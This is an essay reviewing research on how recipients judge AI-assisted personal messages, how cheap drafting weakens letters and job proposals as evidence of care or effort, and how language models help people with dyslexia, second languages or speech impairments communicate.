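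*Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2027) reports four studies with 2,507 participants in which leaders were reluctant to let an AI assistant deal with employees on their behalf, mainly because they felt it would keep them from showing employees that they cared. They were most reluctant when the subject was sensitive, and less reluctant to delegate to a human assistant. In the Ohio State experiment, by contrast, recipients didn't clearly distinguish between AI and human help. Leaders may be overestimating how much employees would prefer a human assistant, or the difference between AI and human help may matter less to people when a friend gets help with a message than when a boss hands over a whole conversation.

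### Effort, deception, evidence and occasion

These studies suggest four explanations for the penalty, and none of them fits everything.

| Explanation | Findings that support it | Findings that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| The sender made less effort | Perceived effort accounted for the harsher judgments in *A Costly Co-Pilot?* | Buyers of printed cards make little effort but feel no guilt, and few readers of letters complained about effort |
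| The sender deceived the recipient | People feel guilty about secret help but not about printed cards | Honest users paid a penalty, and Vanderbilt had credited ChatGPT |
| The message became weaker evidence of character | John seemed less warm when he thanked or apologized, but no colder when he boasted or blamed | John also seemed less competent, whatever he wrote |
| The occasion was unsuitable for AI | People objected far more to AI in letters and vows than in factual texts or code | None directly, but it doesn't say what makes an occasion unsuitable |

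Deception explains the senders' guilt better than it explains the recipients' disappointment. It must add to the disappointment when a recipient discovers that the sender kept the AI's role secret, as the replies to the wife's post suggest. But most of these experiments found a penalty even though they gave participants no reason to think the sender had hidden anything.

The other three explanations fit together fairly well. Thanks, apologies and condolences are supposed to show how the sender feels. Effort and word choice are both signs of feeling, so a recipient who learns that the sender used AI has less to go on. Readers of a tutorial worry instead about whether the author knows the subject, because a tutorial isn't supposed to show feeling. On this account, AI is less suitable the more the recipient relies on the message as evidence about the sender. This is an interpretation, since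 no single experiment varied all four causes, but it explains more of the results than effort or deception does alone.

It also explains why the early Ohio State result has only partly held up. Later studies confirmed that people think less of a sender who had help, and Givi and colleagues found that secret human help troubles senders as much as AI does. But how much less people think of the sender appears to depend heavily on the kind of message, the amount of help and the reader's familiarity with AI.

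### What an imaginary friend can't show

Nearly all of these experiments used vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary situations. Participants had no history with John or the grateful letter writer, and nothing to lose by thinking badly of them.

A shared past could make the penalty much smaller. Suppose we treat the average scores for John's apology as rough probabilities. If Ana thought there was a 50% chance that Ben was a warm person, an apology in his own words would raise it to 75%, and one with an AI label would leave it at 50%. If years of friendship had already made her 95% sure, his own words would raise that only to about 98%. The label would then make a difference of about 3 percentage points instead of 25.

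But Ana probably wants to know how Ben took her father's death, not whether he is a warm person in general, and the note may be her only evidence. Their friendship could even make the discovery worse, because she would have expected more from him than from a stranger.

Vignettes also leave out most of what happens when somebody finds out. The researchers tell participants about the AI, so they don't catch the sender hiding it. Participants can't ask the sender for an explanation or reread old messages, and the experiment ends a few minutes later. Khadpe and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test whether people would treat John differently afterward.

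Research on real messages fills only some of these gaps. *From Text to Self*, by Fu, Foell and colleagues, used a one-week diary and interviews to study people who wrote with AI tools, but not the recipients of their messages. The Cornell chat experiments did ask recipients, but they had only just met their chat partners, and they suspected AI use rather than finding out about it.

None of these studies followed two friends from before a discovery until months after it. Accounts like those Wang and Luppi collected come closest, but they usually stop soon after the discovery, while the writer is still deciding what to do.

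## What can a thoughtful message still show about the person who sent it?

Once Ana learns that a model wrote Ben's note, she may start to wonder whether other people write their own messages. A friend could write every word of the next long, warm letter she receives, and she couldn't easily tell. Before language models she had less reason to wonder, because people who didn't care about her seldom took the trouble to write her a long letter.

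*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) calls such a letter a mental proof, an observable act that gives credible evidence of a state of mind, such as care, knowledge or an intention. People need mental proofs because anyone can write "I care about you", including someone who is pretending in order to borrow money. Friends often believe each other without proof, and a reputation or a contract can also keep people honest. But feelings are hard to check, and people usually have to apologize when the other person trusts them least.

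### Acts that are hard to fake

An act can prove something about a person's mind if it is too hard to fake. Economists and biologists call this costly signaling. Some gazelles leap high when wild dogs approach, and the dogs tend to chase the ones that leap less. Leaping uses energy that a slow gazelle can hardly spare, so it shows the dogs which gazelles they probably won't catch.

People send a letter if they expect to gain more from it than it costs them. The letter therefore separates caring friends from indifferent ones if

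benefit to a caring friend > cost to a caring friend, and

benefit to an indifferent friend < cost to an indifferent friend

Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe two ways this can happen. In one, writing takes everyone the same effort but the benefit differs. Suppose a long letter takes 3 units of effort, and staying close to Ana is worth 5 to a caring friend and 2 to an indifferent one. Only the caring friend writes. If a model cuts the effort to 1, both write, and Ana can no longer tell from the letter whether the sender cares.

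In the other, the benefit is the same but the effort differs. A friend who has been thinking about Ana's father can easily fill a page about him, while one who barely remembers him has to struggle. Say the page takes the first friend 2 units of effort and the second 8. A letter then works as proof whenever a convincing one is worth between 2 and 8 units to the sender. If a model halves the effort for both, the range shrinks to between 1 and 4, so a letter can still prove something, but only when the sender has less to gain from it. If a convincing letter is worth 5, the indifferent friend will now write one too.

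An act can also prove that a person knows something, if only someone with that knowledge could do it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo take this idea from cryptography, where a proof of knowledge is a test that someone who knows a secret can always pass and someone who doesn't will almost always fail. Ben's own draft, about a man who got lost on the way to the coast and refused to ask anyone, is a loose version of this, since few people could have written it.

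A good apology shows both understanding and thought. Suppose Ben missed the funeral. If he understands what he did and how it hurt Ana, that shows he knows better now, and if he has put some thought into the apology, that shows the friendship matters to him. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that an accurate but offhand apology fails, and so does a heartfelt apology for the wrong thing. A model can write an apology that appears to show both understanding and thought.

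### How much Ana should believe a long letter

Suppose Ana thinks that half of the people who know her care about her loss. Of those who care, 60% would send a long letter, and of those who don't, 10% would. (All of these figures are invented.) By Bayes' theorem, the chance that someone who sends a long letter cares is

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

Now suppose that drafting becomes so cheap that 90% of the caring people and 60% of the indifferent ones send a long letter. The chance is then

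0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.60

The letter has gone from strong evidence to hardly any. It may be easier to see why with 100 people of each kind.

| | Before cheap drafting | After cheap drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from people who care | 60 | 90 |
| Letters from people who don't | 10 | 60 |
| Chance that someone who writes cares | 86% | 60% |
| Chance that someone who doesn't write cares | 31% | 20% |

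The drop from 86% to 60% applies to every letter whose origin Ana can't determine, including one that a friend stayed up until midnight writing without any software. Sending nothing wouldn't help that friend, because silence now counts against people more than before.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo give a harsher example. People who text a crisis hotline may be comforted mainly because somebody listened to them. If they suspect that volunteers paste their messages into a model, they may lose that comfort even when a volunteer wrote every reply.

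But honest senders lose credit only if recipients adjust. The people who read Alex's email barely allowed for the possibility that a chatbot wrote it unless somebody raised it. If Ana is like them, she'll remain 86% sure of letters that warrant only 60% confidence. Indifferent senders would then benefit from her overconfidence, and honest ones would lose nothing for now. Hiring is an easier place to find out whether readers adjust, because strangers judge many letters and researchers can see what they decide.

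### Job applications before and after AI

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT was released about halfway through this period. In April 2023 the site added its own tool that writes a proposal with one click, and employers can't see which freelancers used it.

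The researchers had a language model grade how well each proposal fitted the job. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details of the post and understood how hard the task was. The other four were more general, such as clear English and relevant experience. The score was

score = 18/28 × (2 × points for tailoring + general points)

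which runs from 0 to 18. Proposals that freelancers had copied almost word for word from their other applications got no points for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favor these proposals, because freelancers who spent longer on a proposal generally wrote a more tailored one and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Yet the average proposal took only about a minute and a half, including the time to read the post. So an act can be informative even if it takes little effort, as long as most people who don't mean it won't bother.

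After AI tools spread, the same improvement was worth only $14.85. Scores rose on average but no longer predicted who would do the job well. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower. The time a freelancer spent still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer that time from the text.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed written proposals as a source of evidence. Employers in this simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the real market, proposals haven't lost all their value as evidence, since employers still paid something for a tailored one.

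A second study shows what happened to people who didn't use the tool. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analyzed 5.8 million applications on the same site from the eight months around the tool's launch. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap between the important words in a proposal and those in the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and being contacted by an employer weakened by 52%, and by 36% for proposals written without the site's tool. Some of those freelancers may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers apparently discounted all tailored proposals, including those people had written themselves. Freelancers who wrote their own were in the same position as the invented friend who sat up until midnight. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly, perhaps because they could compare the new proposals with the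 old.

Columbia Business School describes experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues that also found a loss, though a smaller one. Generative AI made evaluators 4 to 9% worse at distinguishing skilled candidates from less qualified ones.

### Details that the model doesn't have

Another hiring study had a different result. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only some of the students could use ChatGPT, and the company recruiters who graded the letters didn't know this. ChatGPT raised the grades, most of all for weaker applicants, but didn't make recruiters more likely to offer an interview.

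The reason seems to be that ChatGPT improved the wrong parts. It helped with introductions and conclusions, while recruiters cared about clarity and why the applicant wanted the job. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with their motivation, but that section didn't get noticeably better. They were using GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but each student would also have to tell a newer model why they wanted to work at Philips.

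That may explain why the freelancers' proposals lost so much of their value. A proposal is tailored to the job post, which the site's tool had. A letter about why someone wants a job, or what they remember about a friend's father, depends on information only the sender has. Easy drafting makes long letters common, but it doesn't help an indifferent friend describe a drive he never took or has forgotten. If the letter Ana received mentions how her father refused to ask for directions, she can still infer a good deal about its sender.

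Ana can't infer quite as much as she once could. Software with access to Ben's mailbox might find a mention of the drive without Ben thinking of it. And she might take an invented detail for a real one if it concerns something she wasn't there for.

Ordinary signs of effort are easier to fake. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study based on interviews about AI at work, describes an employee who edited AI-generated reports before sending them to colleagues and added a grammatical mistake to make them look human-written. Doing this well takes some effort, because the sender has to know what gives AI text away, but that effort isn't directed at the reader or the subject.

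### Messages that take longer to read than to write

Faster drafting with AI also changes how sender and recipient divide the work. At 40 words a minute for typing and 240 for reading, a 3,000-word email takes 75 minutes to type and about 12 to read. Anyone who typed one had to think it was worth at least an hour of their time, which gave the recipient a reason to spend 12 minutes reading it. When a model drafts the email, the sender may spend less time on it than the recipient does.

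The writer Dan Brooks describes a friend who tutors high-school students and sends their parents weekly progress updates. One parent replied with a 3,000-word email that had section headings and put his son's name in bold every time. Brooks thought ChatGPT had written it and concluded that the father wanted the benefits of a substantial reply without caring enough to write one. Brooks was judging by the style, so he could be wrong, and the father may have spent an evening writing it. Either way, the tutor had to read it in case it contained something important about the boy.

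The recipient may also have to check what the sender didn't. The web developer Rupert describes discussions between an expert and someone who pastes in answers from ChatGPT. Correcting a subtle mistake takes more effort than producing it, so the expert ends up checking a model's output, often unpaid. Martsinovich calls the sender's contribution in such cases a "fake proof-of-thought", because people read text more carefully when someone they respect has passed it on. He exempts senders who have thought the output through and adopted it as their own.

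At work, "workslop" is AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance, so that somebody else has to interpret, correct or redo it. The word comes from *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork* reports that 40% had received workslop in the past month, that each case took about two hours to deal with, and that the monthly cost was $186 per employee.

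The survey came from the research arm of BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem being seen as large, since it advertises its own platform as a remedy in the same infographic that describes the survey's method. One of the researchers told AB magazine that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, AI accounts for only about $31 of it, and bad memos would have cost the rest without AI.

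Still, people who don't sell coaching make the same complaint. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, studied employees of Microsoft, which sells AI tools and has no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults. Relying partly on workslop research, they write that effort the sender saves can create work for the recipient. They call for tools that serve the people who receive AI-supported work as much as those who produce it. Southern (2026) reports in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has complained about unreviewed AI output being passed to coworkers.

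Recipients can respond by putting in less effort themselves. Another interviewee in *The Fabricated Front* assumed a colleague was pasting every message into an AI, so wrote to her as if writing a prompt. "Really ought to just skip the middleman," the interviewee said. If the assumption was wrong, the colleague was reading messages written for an AI.

### Calls, handwriting, meetings and references

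If long messages prove less, people have reason to look for other evidence. Cui and colleagues found that as employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to tailored proposals, the link between a freelancer's reputation score and being contacted grew 22% stronger. The site bases this score on past jobs and reviews, which are much harder to produce with AI. Total hiring and wages didn't noticeably change, so employers seem to have found a workable substitute, at least in the first months.

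Friends don't have reputation scores, but they can call or visit. A conversation has an advantage over a letter because the listener can choose the questions. The cryptographers who developed proofs of knowledge pointed out that someone who writes a proof down has to answer every possible question in advance. Ben could get a model to write a page about Ana's father, but if she asks him on the phone what he and her father talked about in the car, he has to remember or improvise. People can be fed answers during a conversation too, as Milgram showed by giving children a professor's answers through an earpiece, but few people would do that to offer condolences.

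Each substitute is harder for some honest people than for others. Except for the entry on reputation, the table below is based on reasoning about how these acts work, not on measurements.

| Substitute | What makes it harder to fake | Who finds it harder for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | The sender has to answer unexpected questions | People who are deaf, stammer, or are speaking a second language |
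| Handwritten letter | Copying it out takes time, even if a model composed it | People with dyslexia or painful hands |
| Visit or meeting | The sender has to travel and be there | People who live far away, look after children, or can't afford the trip |
| References or reputation | Somebody else has to vouch for past conduct | Newcomers and people without connections |

Handwriting is the weakest of these signs. It shows that Ben spent ten minutes with a pen, but he could have spent them copying out the sentence the AI wrote about her father's illness.

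Relying on references may exclude the most people. Wojtowicz and DeDeo imagine a student in a developing country who doesn't attend a well-known university. She could once have shown her ability and interest by writing a thoughtful email to a professor abroad, and the professor might have replied. Now anyone could produce the same email with a short prompt. A student at a famous university loses less, because the professor can rely on the university's name. On Freelancer.com, more than 70% of the applicants in Galdin and Silbert's data had never been hired through the site, so they had no record there to show employers.

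### Was effort ever a good measure of care?

A skeptic might reply that long letters never deserved so much trust. A fluent writer can produce a moving page in ten minutes without feeling much, while a dyslexic friend may spend an hour on three sentences. Ana sees what each of them wrote but not how long it took. If she takes the full page as greater proof of care, she is partly rewarding a good education. People also write long letters out of duty or vanity.

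The invented figures in the Bayesian example support some of this. Before AI made drafting easy, 40 of the 100 caring people sent no long letter, and Ana would have thought each of them unlikely to care. Afterward, this was true of only 10. But if she assumed that only the people who wrote cared, she would have been right about 150 of the 200 people before and only 130 afterward, because she would overlook fewer caring friends but mistake many more indifferent ones for caring. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that costly signals can be wasteful and unfair, and that people may sometimes be better off when AI makes one useless, depending on what replaces it.

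In hiring, though, Galdin and Silbert looked at the two groups of criteria separately and found that, before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring but not detectably for the general qualities, which included good grammar and a professional tone. Many of the freelancers lived in countries where English isn't the main language, and someone with imperfect English could apparently still show that they had read the post and understood the task.

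AI also helped weaker writers less than the skeptic might hope. Cui and colleagues found that access to the site's tool improved tailoring most for people whose earlier proposals had been generic, but they found only weak evidence that it led to more contact from employers. A good proposal is worth less once everybody can produce one. Freelancers who spent longer editing the tool's draft were more likely to get the job, although more than three-quarters of these proposals went out within a minute of the freelancer clicking on the tool. Freelancers may have edited more when a job suited them, so the editing itself may not have won them the work.

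Help with expression can leave the evidence about the sender intact. Both Cui and colleagues and Abbas Nejad and colleagues cite an experiment from before ChatGPT in which a writing assistant suggested spelling and grammar corrections to résumés that freelancers had already written. Employers hired more of the freelancers who had this help and were no less satisfied with them afterward. The corrections made the freelancers' actual experience easier to see. A friend who struggles with spelling could benefit in the same way, because correcting his three sentences would leave Ana with everything he had said about her father.

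## When does a model help the sender say what they mean?

Besides correcting spelling, a model can sometimes bring a message closer to what the sender meant. Suppose Ben speaks Portuguese and only limited English. Without help, he writes to Ana, "I am very sorry for your father. I call on Sunday." He also wants to mention the drive to the coast, when her father got lost and refused to ask for directions, but he can't tell that story in English without seeming to make fun of him. If he writes the note in Portuguese and a model translates it accurately, Ana can read the whole story.

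By the invented figures used earlier, Ana got about 13.6 bits of information about Ben from his full draft. In his limited English, Ben can express only his decision to write and his plan to call, which come to 4 bits. So Ana learns less than a third as much about him from the note he worded himself as from the one worded entirely by a model.

An AI-assisted message can therefore be more the sender's own than an unaided one, if the sender already has something to say but struggles to put it into words. This doesn't apply to the note Ben got from one line, because he had given the model almost nothing to express. The sender also has to be able to tell whether the model got it right, which is often hardest for the people who need the most help.

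### Second languages and dyslexia

*Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) includes comments from writers about using AI in several languages. A teacher with many Spanish-speaking students found AI translations imperfect but accurate enough to improve communication with them. A Hausa speaker praised the translations but thought AI struggled with tone and with how words fit the culture. A German speaker had the impression that the people who trained it didn't know the subtleties of German.

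The last two noticed these problems because they were judging writing in their own language. Ben would be judging English, and he might not notice that a phrase is too grand for a friend. He could ask for a translation back into Portuguese, but that would be more likely to reveal a wrong fact than a wrong tone.

People with dyslexia face a similar difficulty, since dyslexia can slow down reading as well as writing. Researchers had adults with dyslexia test LaMPost, an email-writing aid built on an early language model. According to *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* (2026), the users were enthusiastic about having AI rewrite their text, but the model's mistakes made it unreliable. Models have improved a lot since then, but a dyslexic sender would probably still find three sentences, read aloud by software, much easier to check than a page.

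### Softening a blunt message

Some autistic people use a model to adjust their tone. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analyzed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr, and based their findings on people who described themselves as autistic. These people used ChatGPT to soften their own messages and to work out what other people's messages meant.

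One of them wanted to tell a coworker, roughly, that three messages in a week had produced only a vague "later" while customers were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note saying that the writer's part of the system was working and that the coworker would need to take the lead. The writer presumably wanted the anger removed, but the part of the note quoted in the post also leaves out the three earlier messages, which the coworker may have needed to hear about.

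Another user relied on ChatGPT more and more, until they could not send an email without it. They described this as "computer algorithms interacting with people through me" and called it the "ultimate masking". Masking means suppressing autistic traits to fit in, which many autistic people find exhausting. In Goffman's terms, the user had gone from author to animator. Ma and colleagues suggest that each email that went well made the problem worse, because it seemed to confirm that the user's own way of writing was inadequate.

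Posts like these show that the same help can express one person's meaning and replace another's, and that it may do both for the same person over time. We can't tell from them how common either experience is.

### How seven letters become a sentence

Many people who can't speak use a device that speaks or displays what they type. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) note in *It's Complicated* that speech can exceed 150 words a minute, while people using some of these devices write about two. At that rate, Ben's 26-word note would take about 13 minutes.

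A model can save much of this work by expanding abbreviations. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication*, describe a system called SpeakFaster, which people can operate with their eyes:

1. The user types the first letter of each word, such as "ishpitb".
2. The model uses these letters and the conversation so far to propose five sentences. If "I saw him play in the bedroom" is among them and is what the user meant, the user selects it and the device says it aloud.
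3. If no sentence is close, the user spells out all or part of a word, such as "bedr", and the model proposes five more.
4. If only one word is wrong, such as "backyard" instead of "bedroom", the user selects it and sees other words that start with the same letter.
5. If all of this fails, the user can still type the words in full.

In simulations with sentences of up to ten words, the initials alone were enough about two-thirds of the time. Without the earlier conversation, that share fell by about half. Two people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles, wrote 29 to 60% faster with the system than with an ordinary predictive keyboard.

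*Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) treats such abbreviations as a compressed signal from which the model reconstructs what the user intended. That seems right for initials, because the user has a whole sentence in mind and can recognize it on the screen. Ben had no full message in mind for his one-line prompt to compress. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) describes systems that fall in between, building a sentence from keywords, details about the user and what the other person has said. These leave more of the content to the model than initials do.

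SpeakFaster's last step matters most for control because it lets the user say anything, however improbable. But correcting a suggestion takes far more effort for people who depend on these devices than for Ben, who can delete a word in a second. Someone who types with their eyes may let "backyard" stand because it is close enough, and Frisch and colleagues expect that tired users may increasingly accept longer predictions.

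### Jokes and a bouquet of carrots

Users sometimes give up control willingly. For *Why So Serious?* (2024), researchers interviewed seven speech-device users about humor, then had five of them try interfaces that helped them make jokes. Most of those interviewed felt they were always behind in conversations, and a joke isn't funny when it comes a minute late. The most automatic interface listened to the conversation and offered a finished joke.

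Participants using the same software relied on it to different degrees. One, asked what she thought of pineapple on pizza, let the model answer that it was "like a funky dance party in your mouth". She later said that the AI had matched her intentions "and also influenced it". Another asked the model for a new joke at least 24 times, used only three, with edits, and otherwise typed their own. A third ignored the suggestions and wrote every word.

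Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* describes Bradford Smith, who has ALS and a brain implant. He chooses among replies written by AI, and a copy of his voice reads his choice aloud. When a friend asked what to give a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked the suggestion of a "bouquet of carrots" and readily admitted that the idea wasn't his. He had still judged it a good answer for his friend, so the advice was his even though the AI came up with the joke.

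This question doesn't arise with a different implant, which decodes the words a man with ALS is trying to say. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that the man used it independently for two years and could work full time. Both he and Smith need AI to speak, but Smith's software proposes things he might like to say, so only Smith has to decide whether to adopt a model's idea.

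### A model trained on one person's messages

If an ordinary model doesn't sound like the sender, it may help to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case the sender's own writing. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually thorough attempt. Tobias Weinberg has had a speech impairment since his teens, so he types on his phone and shows people the screen.

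Over seven months, Weinberg saved 19,764 of his messages from face-to-face conversations. The researchers split each message after every word to make training examples. Given "hello," the model had to produce "how are you?", and given "hello, how" it had to produce "are you?". Training OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini this way cost about $120. For the next three months, the model suggested continuations as he typed, and he could accept as many of the words as he liked.

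Some of the model's suggestions were very good. When he typed "knish is" to a colleague, it added that it was a Jewish food, "basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes", which is how he talks. It switched between English and Argentine Spanish as he does. He once typed only 8 words of a 25-word message explaining his research to a Venezuelan he had just met, and the message described his work accurately.

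At other times the model produced things he hadn't meant to say. It brought up his religion when he was introducing himself to academics, and it pulled conversations toward topics and words he had used before. When he was describing a study, he accepted an ending he hadn't intended because it was accurate. The model's training messages were also politer than the way Weinberg talked with his friends, because he had avoided swearing and dark jokes while collecting them so that the model wouldn't learn them, and the researchers had filtered out 269 messages as potentially offensive.

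This is one person's experience, and he helped build the system. Results elsewhere vary. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) argues that models can now imitate a person's style accurately and cheaply. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) finds the earlier evidence more mixed. It reports that simple prompts with a few writing samples often fail, and that some authors are easier to imitate than others. Even a perfect imitation of Ben's style would only show Ana how he writes, and she wants to know what he thinks now.

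### Credit for a personalized model's work

Readers seem to treat text from a personalized model as more the sender's own. In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, participants read about Robin, who skims a helpful blog post and then publishes it. In different versions of the story, Robin wrote the post by hand, generated it with a standard model, or generated it with a model trained on Robin's earlier writing. Participants rated how much credit Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table compares the ratings for the two models with those for writing by hand.

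| Country | Credit with a standard model | Credit with a personalized model |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 points less | 4.2 points less |
| United States | 24.7 points less | 7.2 points less |
| China | 11.8 points less | 6.7 points less |

None of the differences in the last column was large enough to rule out chance. Robin got nearly full credit for a post Robin had barely read, apparently because the model had learned from Robin's past work. A mistake in the Singapore survey spoiled the comparison with writing by hand, but Robin got 17.6 points more credit with the personalized model than with the standard one. When the post was harmful, British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing the post by hand.

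*Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* found a similar increase in credit for paintings. But as Weinberg and colleagues summarize *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, personalization alone didn't make writers feel that they owned a text, and their sense of ownership grew mainly when they had more influence over the result. For condolences, influence is a better standard than personalization. If a personalized model wrote to Ana, it would sound like Ben because of his past effort, but he might have made no effort for her.

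*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses an influential argument that people who write with AI can be fully blamed for the result but earn less praise for it. Applied strictly, this would be hard on someone who can't write without help, since they could never earn full credit for anything they wrote.

### Is the model part of the sender's mind?

We could avoid that conclusion by counting the tool as part of the person. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else might remember it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the job of memory, so Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. If a speech device does the job of finding words, asking how much it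 contributed might be as odd as asking how much of a sentence came from the speaker's memory.

Clark and Chalmers mention four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind, though they are unsure about the last. Weinberg's model only partly has these features.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | Weinberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| It is reliably there | He always carries it | It failed on a camping trip and in the subway, because it needs a connection |
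| He can use it easily | He opens it | Suggestions appear as he types, unless the connection is slow |
| He trusts it automatically | Yes | No, he judges each suggestion |
| He accepted its contents earlier | He wrote them | He wrote the messages, but not the text that OpenAI had already trained the model on |

The third feature, automatic trust, creates a problem. It is safe for Otto because his notebook contains only what he put there. If Weinberg trusted his model the same way, he would tell new colleagues about his religion whenever it came up. But as long as he checks each suggestion, the model works more like an assistant than part of his mind.

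A defender could reply that words also come to people without being chosen, many of them borrowed from others, and that people reject some before speaking. The model once suggested "doradito", a young Argentine's word for a nicely browned pizza crust. The word wasn't in the training messages, but Weinberg would have said it himself. To him, the suggestion may have felt much like a word coming to mind.

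The reply is weaker for a standard model that millions of people share. If Ben and Ana's cousin both use one, both might send her "I'll always remember how welcome he made me feel", and the sentence wouldn't have come from either man's life. The developer can also change the model overnight, whereas the shop that sold Otto his notebook can't rewrite it. The argument works best for tools like SpeakFaster, where the user already has a sentence in mind and only needs help to type it.

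### Many writers, one style

A shared model can also make its users sound alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects from their own cultures, with or without suggestions from a model. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', but improved the Americans' efficiency more.

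Tone can shift in the same way. Ma and colleagues found that everyday use of ChatGPT favored the professional manners of non-autistic people. One of the freelance writers thought AI made texts "correct yet missing a soul". The UK writers who approved AI paragraphs about politics also seemed more alike.

People without a particular difficulty may gain little from using a model. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users of a model reported about as much struggle as people who wrote alone, and their essays sounded less like them. For someone who types two words a minute, being able to join a conversation at all may be worth losing some individuality.

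A personalized model helps keep its user's writing from becoming like everyone else's, as "doradito" shows, but it can also keep imitating how he used to write. Speech devices also have to provide the sound of a voice. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) generated voices to match the cultural backgrounds of six device users. It concluded that people come to like such voices over time, but that the voices are "rarely fully one's own".

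### When the recipient knows the reason

Like the artist Olivia Tai, Scott Claessens, who ran the experiments on love letters and code, told ABC News that dyslexia or a partner's different native language could justify using AI. But according to the University of Kent's summary of his experiments, participants thought less of people who used AI for personal messages even when they gave good reasons. This seems to hold even when there is a language barrier. In *AI-Mediated Apology in a Multilingual Work Context* (2023), Glikson and Asscher found that people considered an apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive when they knew the sender had used an AI tool.

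Ana can know why Ben used a model without knowing what it added. If she knows that his English is limited, she may not mind the help, but she still can't tell whether "heartbroken" translates a word he chose.

People who use speech devices have more to lose from this doubt, because it can apply to everything they say. Frisch and colleagues warn that AI features may give others the false impression that the software controls the message. Weinberg's friends knew why he typed and could watch the suggestions appear on his screen, but one told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." He had accepted no words from the model in about 98% of the messages he composed during those three months.

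## Does it help to tell the recipient, or to ask first?

Ben could remove this doubt by telling Ana what the model did. She would then know how to take "heartbroken" without having to guess from the style. But the experiments on apologies and love letters suggest that she would also think less of him, and if he says nothing, she will probably never suspect anything. Many senders stay silent for this reason.

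Senders and recipients also disagree about when a text calls for disclosure. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people to imagine being either the reader or the writer of a text, such as a cover letter, a tutorial or a story. Readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. If personal messages work the same way, the note that AI wrote from Ben's one line is the one Ana would most want to know about and Ben would feel least obliged to mention.

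### What honesty costs

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), measured the loss of trust in a study of 547 participants. Each read either a work email or a social media post in favor of remote work, from someone called JT. The researchers then told them how JT had produced the message. Participants rated how dependable, honest, reliable, sincere and trustworthy JT seemed from 1 to 7, and the table shows the averages.

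| Who wrote the text | Trust in JT, work email | Trust in JT, social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT, using AI to refine and present the ideas | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone, without JT's help or oversight | 4.11 | 4.15 |

JT lost about 1.4 points when AI had written everything. When AI had helped with presentation, JT lost 0.8 points on social media, but the small drop for the email could easily be due to chance.

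When asked about AI use in general, the same people rated disclosure as important (5.4 out of 7). They expected that learning someone had used AI "to help them to write a text" would hardly change their view of it (4.2, where 4 means no change). Sahebi and colleagues call this a disclosure paradox, because people punish disclosure even though they want it and don't expect to punish it.

The paradox seems narrower if we compare that question with the table. The question was about someone who had help, and the participants' prediction was about right for the email but wrong for the social media post. The largest drop was for text that JT hadn't even overseen, which the question didn't mention.

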